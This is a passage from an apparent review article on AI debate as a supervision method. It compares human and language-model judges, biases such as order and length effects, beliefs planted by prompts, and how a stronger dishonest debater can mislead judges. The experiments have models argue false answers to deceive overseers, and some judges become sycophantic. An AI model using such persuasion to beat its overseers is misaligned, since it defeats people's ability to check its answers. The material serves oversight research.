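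One finding from the detective study seems to favour such a checklist. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from the story about the necklace, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about the quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and only three judges cited it in the other two stories combined. Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from style either, since 31 of the 45 who cited it after reading a rewritten debate sided with the debater who had used one of the styles.

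Combining several judges' verdicts is the remedy with the most evidence. Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judgments for each question under each procedure, and calculated how accurate the judges would have been if their verdicts were pooled. Pooling six judgments would have raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the pooling method. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges.

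This is close to what one would expect if judges made their mistakes independently. When each of three judges has an 88% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96

However, the judges of a question did not all read the same debate, because the software generated a new one each time. An honest debater who chose poor quotes in one debate might choose better ones in another, so Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from correcting the judges' mistakes and how much from correcting the debaters'. The test also had only 47 questions, so each was worth about two percentage points.

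Pooling judges' votes cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. In the detective story about the briefcase, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdict were right. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 15% of the time. In the story about the quarterback, where 72% were right, a majority of five would be right about 86% of the time. A panel is therefore more likely than a single judge to give the answer most judges favor, which helps only if a typical judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

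## Human and language-model judges compared

Training a model through debate takes more verdicts than people can easily supply. Elasky and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels can become outdated as the model changes during training. A developer would therefore probably use a language-model judge, as in Google's 2026 experiment on mathematics problems. The results with human judges are a good guide to such training only if models and people tend to misjudge the same debates.

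### People and GPT-4-Turbo on the same stories

Khan and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on questions about stories that neither could read. GPT-4-Turbo was the best of their model judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were 12 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo after a debate, but they were also 12 points more accurate with no help. Debate therefore improved accuracy by the same amount for both, about 28 points, although the human no-help figure comes from a different set of questions.

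Human and model judges differ much more in consultancy. It raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for people but only 6 for GPT-4-Turbo. When half the consultants are honest, an accuracy of 78% means that people believed honest consultants 56 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. For GPT-4-Turbo the difference was 8 points, so it barely distinguished them. A comparison of debate with consultancy that uses only model judges may therefore overstate how much an opposing debater would help a person.

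The researchers also tried to improve a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, by training it on 569 examples from the New York debates. Its accuracy rose when they trained it to give only the correct answer and fell when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. They suspect that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning a way of deliberating that suited it.

People and models also seem to find different debaters persuasive. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 far above GPT-3.5-Turbo as a debater, and this gap was larger than the one between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. But human judges got very similar results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

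*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and model scores for the same debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human scores about as well as a typical person did. But the models gave lower scores overall, separated strong and weak speeches more sharply, and did not reproduce people's ranking of the speeches' sources. Measuring agreement on single speeches can miss these consistent differences.

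A language model that disagrees with human judges is not always wrong. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same experimental court cases as a group of professional judges and followed precedent more closely than they did, much as students had. In law, it is debatable whether that makes the model a better judge. Debate experiments have an answer key, so researchers can at least check which judge was right.

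### Length, order, confidence and unverified quotes

Khan and colleagues describe four errors in their model judges, the first of which is a preference for long speeches. In a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, debaters told to write 200 or 300 words did better than those told to write 100, even when the longer arguments were weaker. This made it hard to tell whether a new way of generating speeches had improved them or only lengthened them. The researchers therefore rejected any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

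People may also prefer longer arguments. The judges in the first 2022 experiment leaned slightly towards them, and verbose speeches in the detective study seemed to help their side, though that result was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues also gave people debates with short or long speeches, but both debaters had the same length limit, so the test could not show whether people favour the side with longer speeches.

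The second error is sensitivity to the order of the answers. The researchers showed each judge the same arguments twice, with answers A and B swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdict most often. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to order as people were, except that people were more sensitive when they had no debate to read.

Later work suggests that better models have less of this weakness but still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight model judges on general grading tasks and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order changed, though even they changed some.

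When small models judge debates, speaking order can matter more than the arguments. Carro and colleagues ran every debate in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 42.4% when it spoke second. For Gemma-3-4B, from Google, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore chose the first speaker in about 70% of debates. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from Anthropic, showed no clear preference for either position.

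The preferred position also depends on the format. In these debates the two sides wrote simultaneously. In an earlier study by the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, and the model judge favoured the second debater. Running each debate in both orders stops either side from benefiting overall, but it does not improve the individual verdicts.

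The third error is overconfidence. On the transcripts that the human judges had read, they were underconfident and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. The model was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the answers swapped positions. Some of this difference may come from how confidence was measured. People chose a rating, capped at 95%, while the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter of its answer.

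The fourth error is that model judges trusted unverified quotes. Khan and colleagues class this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whoever is speaking. The same tendency may explain why model judges did better in longer consultancies, where each extra round brought another question to the consultant and made dishonest consultants less persuasive. Human judges reportedly relied on quotes, but we can't infer from this how they would treat a convincing fake.

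### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which judges already held strong views, unlike the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, which few people have opinions about. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, and asked judges whether each was true or false.

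Half of the 68 human judges shared mainstream scientific views of the pandemic, and half were sceptical of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges started within about two points of each other in the debates, and both gained about seven points. The paper's summary reports 15.2 points for mainstream judges, which is the difference between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. About half of that difference came from consultancy making them less accurate.

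These judges were overconfident, unlike those in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their stated probabilities were slightly more accurate than a constant 50% after debates and considerably less accurate after consultancies.

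The researchers then gave the task to models.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a human persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Each persona described one of the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. Rahman and colleagues see the result as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI systems.

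It is strange that telling a model to be like a particular person should make it more accurate than that person. If the persona had made GPT-4o judge as its human counterpart did, its accuracy should have stayed near 70% and its verdicts should have matched that person's more often. In debates, the model with a persona agreed with the human verdict slightly less often than the plain model did (66.1% of the time versus 67.9%).

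Some agreement is inevitable when both judges are usually right. If people and the plain model made their errors independently, they would agree in

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 58%

of cases. The same calculation for the judges with personas gives about 61%. The plain model therefore agreed with people ten points more often than independent errors would predict, and the model with personas only about five points more often. In consultancy, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

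The 78.5% is therefore evidence that prompting GPT-4o with a persona made it a better judge of debates, but weak evidence that the model could stand in for human judges. The comparison also does not show which part of the persona helped.

### Separating the gain from the final accuracy

Carro and colleagues asked judges for an answer before and after each debate, so their results separate the debate's effect from what the judge already knew. Their 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological topics. One question, about supersonic aircraft, was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

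Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, argued both sides in three speeches of up to 100 words each. The dishonest debater had to keep to a false general position, in this case that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.

The researchers recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507. In the basic debate experiment, 92 people judged one debate each. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

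The 92 debate judges happened to start with low accuracy, so some of their 16-point gain may be a return towards the average. Two other groups also read and judged a debate individually before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Across all 324 people in the three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This gain of about ten points is probably the better estimate.

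The models judged the same debates. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not given them any belief to hold.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, basic experiment | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | No |
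| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | Yes |

Almost all of these models were more accurate than the human judges, even after the humans had read a debate. But most of the models' accuracy did not come from debate. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, whereas the people were not experts and had to rely on what they read.

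GPT-5.2 started at about 85% accuracy, so it could not have gained the 16 points that people did. One way to allow for this is to compare the proportional reductions in error rate. People's error rate fell from 58.7% to 42.4%, a reduction of 28%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 15.2% to 9.6%, a reduction of 37%. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did.

However, a lack of room for improvement cannot explain why models lost accuracy. Gemma-3-4B started at 72.3% and finished below chance, mostly because it followed the order of the speeches. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in debate and in consultancy, where it fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. A judge who already knows a fact has little to learn from hearing it defended, but can still be misled by a good argument against it. No specialist checked the questions, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer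 key.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This may be why the model judges in the hidden-text experiments gained so much more. GPT-4-Turbo had no access to the story, so debate supplied facts it lacked.

### Beliefs planted by a prompt

About half of the people in this experiment began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft do not exist. The models rarely did, so the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In the same prompt, they told the model to judge from that point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

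The following table shows accuracy on the specific question among judges who started with the false general belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People appear to correct themselves more readily than models, but the human figures come from only 45 people and the change is not significant after adjustment for multiple tests. GPT-5.2 was the only model that clearly benefited from debate when it had no planted belief, but it became more firmly wrong when it had one.

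A planted belief may not resemble a human conviction. A person who believes that supersonic aircraft do not exist usually has no better information to fall back on, whereas GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the questions correctly without the prompt. The prompt in effect told the model to set that knowledge aside, but also to give up the assigned view if the arguments were good enough. A model that stays in its role may be following the first instruction too closely, yet this counts as a failure to learn from the debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict.

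The models' answers also followed their planted beliefs more closely than people's answers followed their own beliefs. Before any debate, people's answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, while the models' answers matched the planted belief 87% of the time. In an experiment that put one person and two models in each discussion, the accuracy of models with true and false beliefs differed by 62 to 66 points, compared with about 30 points among people.

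Claude Sonnet 4's response to a single speaker also seems inconsistent with conviction. After consultancy, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its prompt gave it a false belief, and fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. It apparently deferred to the consultant in both cases. In a debate, with a speaker on each side, it could return to the view in its prompt.

The researchers also tried to instill beliefs in three small models by altering their internal activity. They recorded the activity that went with a persona, such as a person with a lifelong fear of flying, and then kept the model's activity close to that pattern while it judged. Used alone, this method instilled the intended belief less reliably than a prompt did. Debate did not significantly improve the models' accuracy with this method, with prompts, or with both. But debate had not helped these models without a planted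 belief either, so the result is little evidence of how beliefs affect debate.

After a debate, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and the models in mixed panels were also about 10 points more confident in answers that fitted the planted belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in answers that were correct. Judges with a false belief therefore tended to be less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a supervisor who discarded low-confidence verdicts would lose many correct ones.

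Human confidence was a better guide to accuracy than the models' confidence. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that sample. But the 74% figure combines people with true and false beliefs, so those with false beliefs could still have had the same problem as the models.

These results are a reason to be cautious about model judges told to take a particular point of view. A model that had learned a falsehood in training, and had no correct answer to suppress, would be more like a mistaken person.

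### Accepting a wrong answer

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that had to accept or reject a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. In their version of consultancy, the stronger model chose its own answer and then defended it. The defence made judges more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In three of the five pairings of models, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in debate, which adds a critic, than in consultancy. They rejected right answers about as often in both. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the more harmful error in training because it rewards the reasoning behind a wrong answer, while a false rejection only withholds a reward.

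Some model judges accept too many wrong answers when they see only the answer, while others reject too many right ones. Qwen3.5-35B made the first error, and its acceptance of wrong answers fell by 35 points when it also saw the critic's opening statement. Claude Opus 4.5 made the second error on the puzzles. Seeing the critic's opening statement increased its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points.

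How much the critic helped also depended on the judge's instructions. The main prompt instructed the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, to distrust the answer's author and work through an example before deciding. In some debates where both sides correctly accepted the answer, the judge rejected it because of a counterexample it had invented, which often contained arithmetic mistakes. A simpler prompt made the judge better at consultancy and cut the critic's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers.

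In one of the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model. When it reached a correct verdict, it had worked through its own check in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where a critic also spoke.

Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, but the COVID-19 experiment is a rough parallel. It measured how often people agreed with the consultant's side before and after the session.

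| Consultant's side | Judge agreed before | Judge agreed after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% | +22 |
| Incorrect (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% | +23 |

A single speaker thus persuaded people by about the same amount whether the speaker was right or wrong. False acceptance occurs with human judges as well as models, although a contested medical claim is very different from a computer program that the judge can test step by step.

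### Panels and votes

Khan and colleagues improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in judging debates by four points by taking the majority of several verdicts. Using more than three verdicts brought no further gain. In consultancies, voting slightly reduced accuracy. Pooling human judgments had helped more. One model asked repeatedly is likely to repeat its mistakes, but the comparison is not quite fair because the people had read different debates about each question, while the model judged the same transcript each time.

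Carro and colleagues tested voting with both kinds of judge. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three after the experiment, so the members of a group never met. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human procedure in the study.

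Simple arithmetic predicts most of voting's advantage over a single judge. If three people each have a 58.6% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right about 62.8% of the time.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. In half of these panels, most of the copies had been given a false belief, and in half of the human groups, most of the people really held one. Splitting the results by majority shows where people and models differed.

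| Majority vote of three judges | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority with a true belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| People, majority with a false belief | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, majority with a true belief | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, majority with a false belief | 12.1% | 12.1% |

A vote only combines the opinions that judges hold after the debate. Debate changed many people's minds before they voted, but it barely changed the opinions of models with planted false beliefs. A vote among seven copies of a model was not significantly more accurate than a vote among three.

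Discussion did not make human judges more accurate either. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to produce conformity. In panels of three, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a judge in the majority 8%. When the researchers required a consensus, the minority judge adopted the majority's answer 54% of the time and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, but that difference could be due to chance.

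Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven that mixed models from several companies. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that combining model judges added little when their verdicts were highly correlated.

### Which errors people and models share

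The last column of the table shows whether people and models have both made an error on the same material, or whether researchers have measured it in each separately or in only one of them.

| Error | People | Language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a dishonest consultant | Common, but they believed honest ones much more often | GPT-4-Turbo believed honest ones only slightly more often | Shared, and worse in GPT-4-Turbo |
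| Following the order of the answers | Small effect in debates | Similar in GPT-4-Turbo, larger in GPT-3.5-Turbo | Shared, but the size depends on the model |
| Misjudging their own accuracy | Underconfident about the stories, overconfident about COVID-19 | GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident about the stories | Differs on the same transcripts |
| Keeping a false belief after a debate | Many corrected it | Some models corrected it and others became more wrong | Differs, but the models' beliefs were planted |
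| Favouring longer speeches | Some signs of it | Clear in GPT-4-Turbo | Not compared directly |
| Trusting unverified quotes | Unknown | Occurred despite instructions | Not compared directly |
| Accepting a wrong answer after hearing its author defend it | Found in research on AI answers and COVID-19 claims | Found on code and puzzles | Not compared directly |
| Checking less once a critic has spoken | Unknown | Found in two of five pairings | Not compared directly |
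| Giving way to a majority | Discussion left accuracy unchanged | Common among copies of one model | Not compared directly |

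## When one debater argues better than the other

In most of these experiments, the two debaters were about equally good at arguing. Such experiments can test whether judges become more accurate as both debaters improve, but not what happens when only the dishonest debater improves, which may be very different.

### From GPT-4 to skilled people

Michael and colleagues argue that debate works better when the debaters are more skilled. They compare the debates between humans to 87 debates in which GPT-4 argued both sides before the same pool of human judges.

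| | Human debaters | GPT-4 debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 78% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 127 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotes | 3% | 35% |
| Judges' rating of the evidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.20 |

The human debaters were clearly better than GPT-4. The judge saw only about half as much of the story in GPT-4's debates, even though they lasted longer. But the six-point difference in accuracy is not statistically significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in GPT-4's favour to 17 points in the humans' favour.

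Michael and colleagues also say that consultancy gets worse as consultants become more skilled, because judges were less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4. That difference is not significant either. We can test both claims together by checking whether having an opponent helped judges more when people argued than when GPT-4 did. Judges were 10.5 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy when people argued, and 2 points less accurate when GPT-4 did. These results differ by about 12.6 points, with a standard error of 8.3, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13% of the time.

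The GPT-4 debates differed from the human debates in more than the debaters' general skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it especially bad at defending false answers. The GPT-4 debates also began only in July, when many judges already had months of practice. Both differences would tend to raise accuracy in the GPT-4 debates, so the true benefit of skilled debaters could be larger than six points.

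Khan and colleagues had a related problem with their models, which often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. If a dishonest debater gave up every time, judges would be right in every debate, but nobody would learn whether debate can expose a determined liar. They therefore recommend optimizing debaters for how often they win across both sides rather than for how accurate they make the judge.

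### Rating the debaters

To compare debaters of different strengths, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some versions wrote a single draft of each speech. Others wrote up to 32 drafts and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive, or revised a draft after reading a critique of it. The tournament had 40 matches, mostly between debaters with similar records. In each match, two debaters argued over 291 questions about stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not read, then swapped sides and debated the same questions again.

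The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are skill scores from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each player wins. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the time, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Only differences matter, so the researchers set the single-draft version of Claude 2.1 at zero and rated the others relative to it.

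They also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Let *H* be the honest debater's rating for defending correct answers, and *D* the dishonest debater's rating for defending incorrect ones. The chance that the honest debater wins is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *H*) / 400))

This is also the judge's predicted accuracy, because the judge is right whenever the honest debater wins.

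Models generally had a higher rating when defending correct answers than when defending incorrect ones, and the difference was larger for models with a higher overall rating. Khan and colleagues then set each model against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

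Much of the range in skill comes from differences between the underlying models, and the evidence linking skill to judge accuracy is weaker at the top of the range. GPT-4-Turbo showed no clear gain from writing more than 16 drafts. Arnesen and colleagues consider the link ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4. Their training experiment supports it but suggests it is modest. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its contests against the version from before this training, but judge accuracy rose by only four percentage points.

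Khan and colleagues also tested weaker debaters before human judges, on 32 questions. This experiment used Claude 2.1, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated −60, whereas the main human experiment had used GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141. Judges were less accurate than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in finished debates had ranged from 86% to 92%.

This is the best evidence that human judges also do better when both debaters are more skilled. But each experiment used different questions, so some of the difference may come from harder stories. Also, model judges rated the debaters, and people would apparently rank them differently.

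### When the weaker debater has the truth

The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) predicts that stronger debaters will sometimes win even when the situation favours their opponent. It suggests studying this by giving two debaters the same method but different amounts of computation.

The tournament included matches of roughly this kind. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts per speech beat the same model with one draft in 77% of debates. For GPT-4-Turbo, extra drafts made much less difference, and the version with 16 drafts beat the version with four in only 53% of debates.

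These win rates are averages over both sides, so they do not directly show how often the truth lost. They do set a limit, however. Suppose the stronger debater wins a share *a* of debates when honest and a share *b* when dishonest. The published win rate is

*w* = (*a* + *b*) / 2

Since *a* is at most 1, *b* is at least 2*w* − 1. When the weaker debater is honest, the fraction of debates the judge gets right is 1 − *b*, which is at most 2 − 2*w*. The table applies this limit to four of the most unequal matches.

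| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Highest possible judge accuracy when the weaker debater was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, revised after critique | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, four drafts and critique | GPT-3.5-Turbo, two drafts | 82.9% | 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, eight drafts | 81.9% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% | 45% |

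In all four matches, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, must have picked the wrong answer more than half the time when the weaker debater was honest. In the first match, it was wrong at least 73% of the time. A large enough skill gap can therefore make a debate less accurate than guessing, at least with this judge.

Part of the stronger debaters' success depended on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo had helped choose or revise their speeches, which gave them an advantage with a judge that shared its preferences. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, the version with 16 drafts beat the version with one draft 64% of the time instead of 77%. At 64%, unlike at 77%, we can't conclude that the truth lost most of the debates in which the weaker version defended it, though it may have.

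The weaker debaters probably lost partly because they quoted poorly. They were more likely to invent quotes, and their genuine quotes tended to be shorter. In a separate test on 150 questions, Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. GPT-4-Turbo, told to trust only verified quotes, was much less accurate when the relabelled quotes belonged to the honest debater. Quote verification thus favours the truth only if the honest debater can quote accurately, since a misremembered line may look like a lie.

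### What a lead in skill could cost

The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how an unequal debate might affect a human judge. Human judges were right in 88% of the debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Two copies have the same overall skill, so in this model the honest copy won more often only because it had the correct answer. The formula gives the size of that advantage:

400 × log₁₀(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 346 points

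Now suppose the dishonest debater is 201 points stronger overall, which is the difference between GPT-4-Turbo at 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at −60. The honest debater's advantage shrinks to 145 points, and the judge's predicted accuracy falls to

1 / (1 + 10^(−145 / 400)) ≈ 70%

A lead of 346 points for the dishonest debater would cancel the advantage of having the truth, and accuracy would be 50%. The next table also shows the accuracy if the honest debater has the same lead, and the average if the stronger debater is honest half the time.

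| Stronger debater's lead, in points | Accuracy if the stronger debater is dishonest | Accuracy if the stronger debater is honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 201 | 70% | 96% | 83% |
| 346 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 500 | 29% | 99% | 64% |

Average accuracy falls slowly at first, because the gain in debates where the honest side is stronger offsets much of the loss in debates where the liar is stronger. With a lead of 201 points, judges would be right 83% of the time overall, five percentage points less than with equal debaters. But they would be wrong in 30% of the debates where the liar was stronger, compared with 4% of those where the honest side was. This difference could easily go unnoticed in an experiment that assigns sides at random and reports only overall accuracy.

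These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them with human judges. The example combines 88% accuracy among people with a skill gap measured with language models. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right in only 76% of debates between its own copies, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points. A lead of 201 points would reduce its accuracy to about 50%.

The size of the lead also depends on the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts faced GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight, the stronger debater won 82% of debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo (a lead of about 262 Elo points), 75% of those judged by Claude 2.1 (about 188 points) and 70% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 144 points). Human judges might see a larger gap between the same debaters, or hardly any.

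The example also assumes that arguing for the truth gives every debater the same advantage, although Khan and colleagues found that weaker debaters gained less from it. Suppose the advantage is 346 points between two strong debaters and only 200 between two weak ones. A reasonable estimate for a match between a strong and a weak debater is the average, 273 points. If the dishonest debater is rated 201 points higher, the honest debater would then be 72 points ahead after counting that advantage, and accuracy would be about 60%, not 70%.

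On the other hand, some questions may have a quote so decisive that no opponent could overcome it, however skilled. If the honest debater had such a quote on 76% of questions, and equally matched debaters each won half of the rest, accuracy would again be 88%. A much more skilled dishonest debater could lower it only to 76%, as long as the honest debater still found every decisive quote. Under the Elo formula, accuracy has no such minimum. How much an unequal debate would mislead a judge therefore depends on how often one piece of evidence can settle the question, and how much skill it takes to find it.

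### Unequal debaters before human judges

No published experiment seems to have varied both the debaters' overall skill and which of them defended the truth, and measured how often human judges were right. Such an experiment would need debates between a strong liar and a weak honest debater, between a weak liar and a strong honest debater, and, for comparison, between equals. About 80 debates of each kind would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 88% to 70%. This is feasible, since the New York team collected 154 human debates.

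The New York debaters must have differed in skill, and the experimenters ranked them separately as honest and dishonest debaters. But the main analysis combines all the pairings, so it does not show whether judges made more mistakes when the dishonest debater was more skilled.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing debaters of unequal skill. Rewriting one side's speeches moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Starting from even odds, that is a lead of about 60 Elo points. If only the liar had this lead in a setting where judges were right 88% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 84%. But style is only one part of skill, and these judges had no verified quotes to rely on. A stronger debater might also find better evidence, notice more of the opponent's mistakes and answer the judge's doubts more directly.

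### Models against expert debaters

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with expert human debaters. They measure persuasion, so they help show how large a skill gap between people and models might be, but not how often the side arguing for the correct answer would win.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. In this format, one side argues for a motion, the other argues against it, and an audience decides who won. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated the anonymised transcript. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

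The win rate corresponds to a lead of only eight Elo points over the model's opponents, and with 100 debates the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 61%. Raters generally scored the model higher than human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence and persuasiveness. Raters' opinions on the motion also tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued for it.

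A verdict on who argued better does not establish which side was right. Motions of this kind usually concern questions of policy or value, which have no known correct answer to check against. A debater who argues well for the wrong answer should lose a debate over a hidden story but may deserve to win an Oxford-style debate. The 51.2% result shows that the model could compete with experienced people, but not whether a judge would detect its lies.

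Newer models have done better in one-to-one conversations without an opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader tried to change a stranger's opinion on a British policy issue. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated chat, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

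The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI kept its advantage. Unrestricted, the models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the models had to keep their replies to about 55 words and write as slowly as people did, they were only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

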